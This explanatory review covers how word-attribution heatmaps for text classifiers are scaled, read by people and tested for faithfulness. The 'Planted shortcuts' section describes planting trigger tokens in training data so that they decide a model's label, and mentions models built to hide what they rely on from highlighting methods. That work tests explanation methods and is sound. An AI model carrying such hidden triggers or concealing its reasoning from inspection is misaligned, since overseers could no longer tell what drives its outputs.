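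*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared two ways of scoring a whole example inside a prompt, adding up its scores or taking the highest one, and found the same overall trend with both. This is more reassuring for research that covers many texts than for someone looking at one coloured sentence.

### From scores to shades

Attribution scores have no fixed maximum, so the program has to rescale them to fit the limited range of colour strengths. A simple rule is to divide every score by the largest one in the text.

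| Message | Word | Score | Divided by the message's own largest score | Divided by the largest score in both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Awful" | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | "service" | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | "again" | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | "Parcel" | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | "came" | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | "Tuesday" | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

With separate scaling, the two heatmaps have identical colours, with one word in full red, one in a paler red and one faintly tinted. "Awful" affected the classifier's score 30 times as much as "parcel" did, but a reader who sees only the second heatmap would think "parcel" strongly influenced the label. No word in that message mattered much, and the label may have come mostly from the classifier's starting score, which is the same for every message.

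A shared scale makes the messages comparable but leaves the second one almost blank. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, an experiment described below, Jacovi and colleagues (2023) stretched SHAP scores, which were no higher than 0.405, to cover the full range of colour. They applied the same stretch to the whole collection, so a given shade meant the same score in every sentence, but full red stood for 0.405 rather than 1. A legend with that number would show readers what the colours mean.

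Another option is to divide each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values. Each colour then shows a word's share of the total, so words in long texts tend to look pale. Explanations of generated text may need rescaling earlier. According to the survey *Usable XAI* (2024), developers should normalise a prompt word's scores for different output words before averaging them, because the scores are not directly comparable. As with the two messages, an output word that barely depended on the prompt can then count as much as one that depended on it heavily.

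### Negative and small scores

Some programs subtract the lowest score before dividing, so that the results always run from 0 to 1:

$$A'=\frac{A-\min(A)}{\max(A)-\min(A)}$$

*MINT* (2025) uses this formula for heatmaps of attention over images. Attention weights are never negative, so the formula does little harm there. But it would turn the Shapley values for "not bad" (+0.5 and −0.1) into 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". "Bad", which lowered the score, would have no colour, while a word with no effect would get 0.17 and a pale tint.

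A scale with two colours that meet at zero avoids this, provided the program divides positive and negative scores by the same number. "Not" then gets the positive colour at full strength, and "bad" gets the negative colour at a fifth of full strength. If the program scaled the two sets of scores separately, both words would appear at full strength.

The colours have no fixed meaning. In *AnyExperts* (2025), which shows heatmaps for images paired with text, red means high importance and blue means low importance. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a rainbow scale in which dark blue marks areas of no interest. Rainbow scales are controversial, but the paper uses one because they are the norm for such maps. Someone used to these displays could easily misread a text heatmap in which blue marks words that counted against the label.

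Programs may also hide small scores to reduce clutter. *DxHF* (2025) cites some support for this, a finding by Joshi and Vogel that people read better when fewer words are highlighted. But small scores can add up. If one word contributes 0.2 and forty others contribute 0.02 each, a cut-off at 0.05 leaves only the first word coloured, although it accounts for just a fifth of the total.

### How people read the colours

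Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers understand a heatmap as intended. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. The participants believed that the colours explained how a program had judged the sentiment of each sentence. For one word per sentence, they answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?", giving 7,500 ratings in total.

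Schuff and colleagues gave every word a random score instead of one computed by a model, drew new scores for each participant, and used the score as the saturation of the red background. Long words, short words, emotional words and commas were therefore all equally likely to be pale. They also used a fixed-width typeface, so the size of the coloured area depended directly on the number of characters.

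The ratings have no correct answers, because a shade of red does not correspond to any particular grade from 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues instead looked for differences between the ratings of equally coloured words. They used a generalised additive mixed model, a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of separate influences. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{impression}=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+\text{personal habits}$$

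Each *f* is a curve fitted to the ratings. The curve for word length shows how the impression changes with length when colour and all other factors stay the same. The fitting procedure penalises complicated curves and lets a curve go flat if its factor makes no difference. The last term accounts for differences between people, some of whom give higher ratings than others or react more strongly to colour. The full model also includes adjustments for individual sentences and for pairs of factors whose effects depend on each other.

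The impression is a number on a continuous scale, which the model divides into seven ratings. In the first study, an impression below −1 corresponded to a rating of 1, and one above 9.22 to a rating of 7.

Schuff and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who saw German sentences and believed the program was checking facts. A third study, with 60 people and English reviews, replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. It also tested two other displays, so only a third of its 9,000 ratings concerned ordinary heatmaps.

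| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German fact-checking, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time on task (number of sentences already seen) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's own sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
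| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

("Yes" means a statistically significant effect on the ratings.)

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the heatmaps as intended. Word length was the only other factor that affected ratings in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, ratings levelled off at around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues think the initial rise comes from the larger area of colour behind a longer word.

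The effects of sentence length and rank suggest that people judge colours by comparison. A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were redder, even when its own colour was the same. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings, perhaps because a longer sentence shows a wider range of shades. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words were a deeper red. This makes the problem with the two customer messages worse. Dividing by each message's own maximum removes information about absolute strength, and readers then compare each colour only with those around it.

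Ratings also rose throughout the first study, but in the German study they levelled off about halfway through. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people start cautiously to leave room for more extreme colours later. Someone who looks at only a few heatmaps may therefore judge them differently from someone who has seen a hundred.

Participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than mild ones with the same colour. They seem to have confused what mattered to the program with what would have mattered to them. One gave a red full stop a 3 and explained that it was unclear why punctuation should be important. This is a serious problem for developers who use heatmaps to find models that rely on the wrong words, because readers tend to discount those words.

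Very pale colours were also a problem. Comments suggested that people sharply distinguish a faint tint from no visible tint, although the underlying scores may hardly differ. A cut-off for small scores would create an actual difference in colour between scores that are nearly equal.

In the German study, words in all capitals scored 1.9 points higher on the impression scale than lower-case words. One grade covered between 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the effect was roughly one grade out of seven. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 1. Numerals and expressions of time such as "today" also got higher ratings, which makes sense if participants were thinking about how they would check a fact themselves.

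The studies differ in too many ways to show why some effects appeared in only one or two of them. The third study had fewer ratings of ordinary heatmaps, which makes small effects harder to detect. Real attributions also tend to be related to their words, unlike the random scores.

### Colour correction and bar charts

Because the statistical model predicts how people will misread a colour, Schuff and colleagues tried using it to adjust the colour in advance. For each word, the program predicts the impression *p* that its colour will make in its actual sentence. It then predicts the impression *p*ᵣₑ𝒻 that the same colour would make on a word in a neutral reference setting. The difference is the predicted bias:

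$$b=p-p_{\text{ref}}$$

If *b* is positive, readers are likely to overrate the word, so the program makes its colour paler. If *b* is negative, the program makes the colour stronger. Each change also affects how the other colours in the sentence rank, so the program goes through the words repeatedly. These adjustments removed 84% of the predicted bias for "I remain unhappy." and 95% for "Great people!"

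These percentages are the statistical model's predictions, and the results with people were less impressive. In the third study, each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart of the scores. Correction flattened the curve for time on task, but time on task had no significant effect with ordinary heatmaps in that study either, so there was little distortion to correct. The corrected colours also introduced a new word-length bias, which Schuff and colleagues describe as different but equally distorting.

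A more basic objection to colour correction is that it can give two words with equal scores different shades, so no legend could match each shade to a score. The right correction may also depend on the language, the task and the reader, since most of the effects varied between studies.

Bar charts did better on word length, flattening its curve almost completely. Every bar has the same width and stands apart from the text, so a long word gets no extra shaded area. The bars also had a visible top and bottom marking scores of 1 and 0. Schuff and colleagues had expected these fixed points to stop people from judging scores relative to one another, but the effect of rank remained. Neither display removed most of the other effects.

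### Neighbouring words

Readers don't take in words one at a time, which matters when a heatmap colours the parts of a phrase separately. Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They used the same rating question and type of statistical model as Schuff and colleagues, with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and an invented fact-checking task. They analysed responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model, after excluding another 12 people from the first group for failing attention checks.

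They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey". With random scores, a more strongly coloured left neighbour in the same phrase raised a word's rating, and a paler one lowered it. This happened only for words with a medium colour. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a strongly coloured one.

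| The medium-red word "York" follows | Likely effect on its rating |
|---|---|
| a deep red "New" | Higher |
| a very pale "New" | Lower |
| a deep red word from outside the phrase | Lower |

(The table applies the results for random scores to the paper's example of "New York".)

Both effects also occur in other kinds of judgement, where psychologists call them assimilation and contrast. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people see a familiar phrase as a whole, so the importance of one word carries over to the others, but see unrelated words as separate and compare them.

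The direction of the effect was less stable. With SHAP scores, the significant influence came from the right neighbour within a phrase, which had no significant influence with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. They present the study as proof that neighbours can affect readers, so basing a correction on it would be premature.

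The same data served as a partial replication of the earlier work. Word length, time on task, capital letters and grammatical role had significant effects with both kinds of score. Sentence length and rank did not have significant effects with random scores, so the evidence that people judge colours relative to the rest of the sentence is weaker than the evidence that word length matters.

One remedy would be to score and colour phrases instead of words. Readers would then not have to average the colours of "New" and "York", but somebody would have to decide which words to group, as with "not bad".

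### Choosing another display

Visualisation research gives a general reason to prefer bars. The University of Washington lecture slides *CSE512 Perception* reproduce a ranking, based on work by Cleveland and McGill, of how accurately people judge amounts from different visual cues. Position on a common scale ranks first, followed by length, with colour last.

People may still dislike bars next to text. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study. A program suggested a type and showed its attention weights as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. Another version showed plain text.

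The experts rated bars the least helpful. For systematic reviews, the average rating was 1.75 out of 5 with bars and 2.58 with background colour. On a standard workload questionnaire, frustration averaged 49 with bars, 30 with background colour and 28 with plain text. None of the displays was rated highly, though, and the experts found the program's stated probability much more helpful, with average ratings above 4.

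Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the displays felt, not how accurately people read the weights, so their finding doesn't contradict the result on word length. Five experts are also too few to settle the matter. But the finding fits with *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025), which warns that marks near the text, or changes to the text itself, can slow word recognition. Bars therefore suit a developer comparing scores within one sentence better than a medical screener reading hundreds of abstracts.

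Larger type is another option. In *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) compared nine ways of making words stand out, and larger type worked best. According to Johnson's lecture slides on the study, 45 people searched for 20 highlighted words among 673. Borders and yellow backgrounds also did well, while italics and wider letter spacing did badly. Each mark was either present or absent, so the experiment shows how quickly people find a mark but not how well they can judge an amount from it.

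Font size can have the same problem as colour when it represents an amount. Alexander, Chang and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 301 people in total (*Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, 2018). Participants saw two marked words in a word cloud and chose the one in larger type. The table shows their accuracy for the smallest size differences tested.

| Feature that could mislead | Favours the word in larger type | Same for both words | Favours the word in smaller type |
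|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters (English words) | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Tall letters such as "b" (made-up words) | 97% | 91% | 68% |

In some of the other experiments with tall letters, accuracy in the last column fell to around 50%, the same as guessing. Alexander and colleagues largely corrected the problem by putting each word in a coloured box sized in proportion to the value. Like the bar charts, the boxes show the amount separately from the shape of the word.

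Some newer displays use colour for something other than amount. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (Gleicher, Leppenan and Bai, 2024) presents AbstractsViewer, a tool for exploring collections of research papers. It marks words in blue to explain a paper's place on a map of the collection, and in yellow to explain why two papers may be similar. Sun describes displays that mark pairs of words or longer spans, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it, which a heatmap of separate words cannot show.

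*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) adds a written explanation to the heatmap. A language model receives an image of the heatmap and a list of key facts, such as which input tokens had the most influence, and describes the pattern in words. A rule-based program compiles the list, so the language model doesn't depend on the image alone for this information. Readers who trust the description don't have to interpret the shades themselves, but the description may contain mistakes.

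## Whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used

Even with a sensible colour scale and a careful reader, a heatmap can mislead if the word scores behind it are wrong. Nobody can look up which words a large network used, so researchers test highlights indirectly, usually by editing the text and measuring how the model's score changes.

### Removing the marked words, or keeping only them

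DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two most common tests their usual form. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept. If *m(x)* is the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the text *x*, and *r* is the set of marked words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\ \text{without}\ r)$$

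$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

A good highlight scores high on comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low on sufficiency, because a small drop means the marked words were enough.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "dull plot, dreadful acting" as negative with a probability of 0.95. The numbers below are invented.

| Marked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
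|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| "dull", "dreadful" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "plot", "acting" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Dreadful" is enough on its own to produce the label, but removing it barely changes the model's output because "dull" is still there. Highlighting both adjectives does well when the test keeps only the highlighted words and when it removes them, while highlighting the nouns fails both tests.

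Highlighting the entire review would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but explain nothing, so a fair comparison needs highlights of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues highlighted the highest-scoring words, up to the average length that people marked in the same collection. They also averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, LIME's highlights had a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.33 for random highlights.

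Researchers still use both tests. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations, applies them to the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

### Three tests with three winners

Different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four features. They add a third test, infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the score:

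$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions, *s* is the model's score and *I* is a randomly chosen change to the input. In the example, each change removes one feature. The full input scores 20, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
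|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation correctly predicts how much the score changes when any one feature is removed, but keeping only its two top features gives a score of just 1. The third explanation is far off on the sizes of these changes, but removing its two top features together lowers the score from 20 to 1.

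None of the tests is wrong. A highlighted word can mean that the model needed it, that the highlighted words would have been enough, or that removing the word would change the model's output by a certain amount, and readers can't tell which from the highlight. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. For example, when an American lender refuses credit, the official interpretation of the rules requires the notice to the applicant to include every principal reason, so a test of such notices should catch omissions.

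### Texts with holes

Both of DeYoung and colleagues' tests give the model texts such as "dull plot, acting", or a row of mask tokens with one word in the middle. As with leave-one-out, the score might therefore fall because the text is strange, not because it has lost information. Hooker and co-workers raised this objection in 2019.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a different justification. For one trained model, removing the words did lower the score, since nothing else changed. The problem is that the size of the drop can depend on things other than what the model learned from data, which is what people expect a highlight to reflect. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word, a program replaces it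 with the mask token, so every attribution compares the word's score with the score of a lone mask. The model never saw a lone mask in training, and its response to one depends largely on the random numbers it started from and on settings its developers chose.

How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how often the models still gave the right label. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower when they replaced the words' vectors with zeros than when they replaced the words with mask tokens.

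One solution is to also train the model on texts with missing words. Each training text is paired with a copy that has the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the results of the faithfulness tests. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and from 34 to 22 on fact-checking. Hase and colleagues explain that an ordinary model makes it easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. A high score on an ordinary model may therefore come partly from its erratic response to unusual texts.

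The same study shows how easily a program can get good scores by optimising for them. A random search tried sets of words and kept whichever scored best on the test. When each method ran the model about 1,000 times, the search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues recommend choosing highlights with a better search method than random search, once the model has been trained on texts with words missing. But if a program chose the highlights by maximising the test score, that score isn't an independent check on them.

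Hooker and co-workers had instead proposed removing the supposedly important words from the data, training a new model and checking whether it does worse. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that this takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label through the choice of removed words, and tests a different model from the one in use.

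They also prefer to prepare the model for masked text during training, by leaving half of each batch of texts whole and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. They then use a statistical check to find signs that the masked test texts are unfamiliar to the model, although the check can't prove that they are familiar. Finally, they mask the tenth of the words rated most important, recalculate the attributions for the remaining words, and repeat. The attributions count as faithful if this masking lowers the model's performance more than random masking does.

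Across 16 datasets, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients. The test also masks words, so it may favour methods that define importance the same way.

Neither solution helps with a model already in use that was trained only on whole texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input can't establish that a highlight is faithful.

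### Planted shortcuts

Another kind of test creates a case where the right answer is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and planted them in part of the training data so that they determined the label. After training, a faithful method should rank those tokens highest.

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" uses three kinds of planted shortcut. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In another, a token decides the label only if a second special token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens decides the label. Real classifiers learn similar rules, such as labelling a film review by the phrase "3 out of 10" and ignoring the rest.

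Bastings and colleagues first checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top for short film-review sentences. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

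| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient, ignoring signs | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. Other researchers had called this method unsuitable because it can't separate words that raise a score from words that lower it. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended a baseline of zeros for text, but replacing it with mask tokens raised BERT's result for a single token from 29% to 71%.

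Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses a token that decides the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it with weaker clues. Passing shows only that the method can find one very strong clue in that model, and the test doesn't check the colours on the other words. Madsen and colleagues add that results from models with planted tokens can't be generalised to other models and datasets, since faithfulness depends on both. The models tested were also far smaller than current language models. Researchers have also built models that hide what they rely on from highlighting methods.

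### Agreement with human highlights

*ERASER* is best known as a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing methods. Its seven datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and reports of medical trials, contain text in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct label. Researchers can measure how closely a model's highlights match the human ones.

This comparison with the annotators' highlights measures plausibility. The annotators marked the text that justifies the answer, without knowing how any particular model reached it. If a model relies on a misleading word, a faithful highlight should differ from theirs. DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction and, for attribution scores, report faithfulness separately.

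Their results show how much the two can differ. In the table, agreement ranges from 0 to 1, and comprehensiveness is the average over the top 1% to 50% of tokens.

| Source of the scores | Film reviews, agreement | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Reading questions, agreement | Reading questions, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
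| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The three methods generally rank in the opposite order on comprehensiveness from their order on agreement with people. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. For fact-checking, however, LIME ranked first on both measures.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024; final version 2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found a similar conflict when they extended the comparison to pairs of words and pairs of phrases. They tested two models, BERT and BART, on two tasks that each involve a pair of texts: checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They calculated scores from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which gave 12 comparisons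 between the three types of highlight. Phrase pairs usually contain more words, so they gave every type the same number of tokens. They also counted how often the model's label changed rather than how far its probability fell.

Single-word highlights were the most comprehensive in seven of the 12 comparisons, and word pairs were in the other five. Phrase pairs never ranked first, probably because they include words that make a phrase readable but don't affect the label. But phrase pairs and word pairs matched human highlights better than single words did, and single words often matched them less well than random highlights. On fact-checking with BERT, for example, single-word highlights from the three methods scored between 57% and 61% for agreement, and random ones scored 63%.

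Phrase pairs also did best on sufficiency in seven comparisons. This result may be unreliable, because higher scores are better under the paper's formula but lower scores are better according to its chart captions.

A further test measured whether highlights help someone predict the model's answers, using a second model in place of a person. Phrase pairs helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons, with gains of up to 7.9 points over no highlights. Highlights can evidently help predict a model's answers even when they leave out words the model depends on.

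### Favourite positions and favourite words

If a classifier has nothing to learn from, its highlights shouldn't favour any word or position. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this idea to test six attribution methods for bias: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and each of these two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

Kamp and colleagues generated sequences of 20 tokens and gave each sequence a random label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and the third shuffled a fixed set of different punctuation marks. Each dataset had 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, with different random starting values. As intended, the models did no better than chance.

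For every test sequence, they recorded which token each method scored highest. They then measured how unevenly these choices were spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The table gives the averages for the six methods.

| Sequences | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
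| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The newer model tended to show weaker preferences for certain positions but stronger ones for certain tokens. These averages combine methods with very different results. With full stops and commas, plain gradients reached 0.66 for position on ModernBERT, and their choices were concentrated at the start of the sequence. LIME scored 0.07 on the same models.

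Some of these preferences may come from the model itself. A network that has learned nothing useful could still respond slightly more to its first token, and a method that picked that token would then be correct. But 0.66 and 0.07 come from the same ten networks, so much of the difference is due to the choice of method.

The standard tests did not detect any of this. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, all six methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Plain gradients scored 0.00 on both, which is the score a good highlight should get for sufficiency. The scores were near zero because the model's probabilities barely changed, whatever was removed. The tests can therefore mislead developers about models that have learned their task badly, which are the ones they most need to inspect.

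Kamp and colleagues also tested groups of three real sentences, in which either all three described a cause or none did, in all six possible orders. The models could now do the task almost perfectly. If order made no difference, the word with the highest attribution score should appear equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT, it appeared slightly more often in the last. For ModernBERT on the texts about causes, the position bias was 0.01 with LIME but 0.11 with SHAP.

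### Different methods on the same text

Two methods can give incompatible explanations for the same sentence. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" is the most important token according to the size of the gradient, the least important according to both LIME and gradient times input, and in the middle according to integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate actors' names with good reviews could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

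The low correlations that Krishna and co-workers measured show that such cases are common. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and co-workers that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. The tests don't settle which method to prefer either, because studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which is most faithful.

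Using artificial data, Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others in its choice of positions also had the strongest position preference. This held in all six combinations of dataset and model. It is a reason to be suspicious of an outlier, but methods that agree can still be wrong, because methods with similar calculations can share a mistake.

### The dispute over attention

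In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights show which words matter to a model. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights did show this, they should agree with other measures of importance. The two found little correlation between attention weights and either gradients or leave-one-out scores. They could also often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

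Madsen and colleagues point out that the first finding is evidence against attention only if the other measures are faithful, a limitation that Jain and Wallace acknowledged.

In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the argument that attention weights don't explain a prediction if different weights can lead to the same one. A model learns its attention weights together with all its other parts, so swapping in new weights after training doesn't show that the original ones were irrelevant. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. If different weights can lead to the same prediction, attention isn't the only possible account of it, but it may still be one of them. They proposed tests for when attention is informative, including a comparison with a model that spreads its attention evenly over all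 words.

Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. Later results for transformers are mixed. DeYoung and colleagues' results count against attention, but Sun and colleagues found that attention gave the most comprehensive single-word highlights for BERT. The two groups used different attention weights, however. DeYoung and colleagues took them from an extra layer they added on top of BERT, while Sun and colleagues took them from the most important head in BERT's own last layer.

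Kamp and colleagues cite work by Xiao and co-workers showing that, in large language models, the first tokens of a prompt attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. A heatmap of attention weights would therefore colour the opening words of almost any prompt.

Newer methods such as Grad-ELLM and HETA therefore combine attention with gradients or other measurements. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses LIME and Kernel SHAP for its explanations instead of attention, partly because of the results in *ERASER*. The *ERASER* results come from much smaller models, so they are a reason to test attention weights before showing them to anyone. LIME and SHAP scores need the same test.

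## What an accurate highlight still leaves out

An attribution can be correct by its own definition and still leave out what readers want to know. Suppose a spam filter blocks a charity's raffle email, which has the subject line "free prize". The charity wants to know whether removing one of the two words would get the email through. Here are three invented filters that all give the subject line a spam score of 1.

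| Filter | Score with neither word | Score with one word | Score with both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Adds 0.5 for each word | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Needs either word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added. In the first filter, a word adds 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. In the second filter, it adds 0.5 in either order. In the third, it adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. The average is 0.5 in every case, so all three filters produce the same highlights. But removing one word lowers the score to 0 in the first filter and 0.5 in the second, and doesn't change it in the third.

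Integrated gradients also gives each word 0.5 for all three filters if their formulas are *ab*, (*a* + *b*)/2 and *a* + *b* − *ab*. Leave-one-out does answer the charity's question, giving each word 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three filters respectively. But it would leave both words uncoloured for the third filter, which is its usual problem with redundant words.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

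Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this problem is widespread. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

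SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's attribution and wants to choose between two descriptions of what happens when that feature changes slightly, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". For any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right among all the models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among those that fit the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. No rule based on the attribution alone can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

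A page's owner may want to know how another mention of a word would change the page's score. An attribution doesn't show this, because it measures the total change from a baseline. Suppose a ranker's only feature is how often a page mentions "saxifrage", and it penalises too much repetition. The score is 0 without the word, 0.9 with three mentions, 0.6 with five and 0.4 with six. In a second ranker, the score rises steadily to 0.6 with five mentions and keeps rising. If the baseline is a page without the word, any complete attribution method gives "saxifrage" +0.6 on a page with five mentions in either ranker. But a sixth mention would lower the page's score in the first ranker and raise it in the second.

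The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks of moderate size are. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the spam filters, although they illustrate the same problem.

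The theorem is about what users can learn from methods that have the two properties. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as being about which properties a method can combine. The theorem also doesn't imply that every attribution misleads. If the user knows that a model is linear, for instance, the attribution does reveal the direction of the effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. They checked whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

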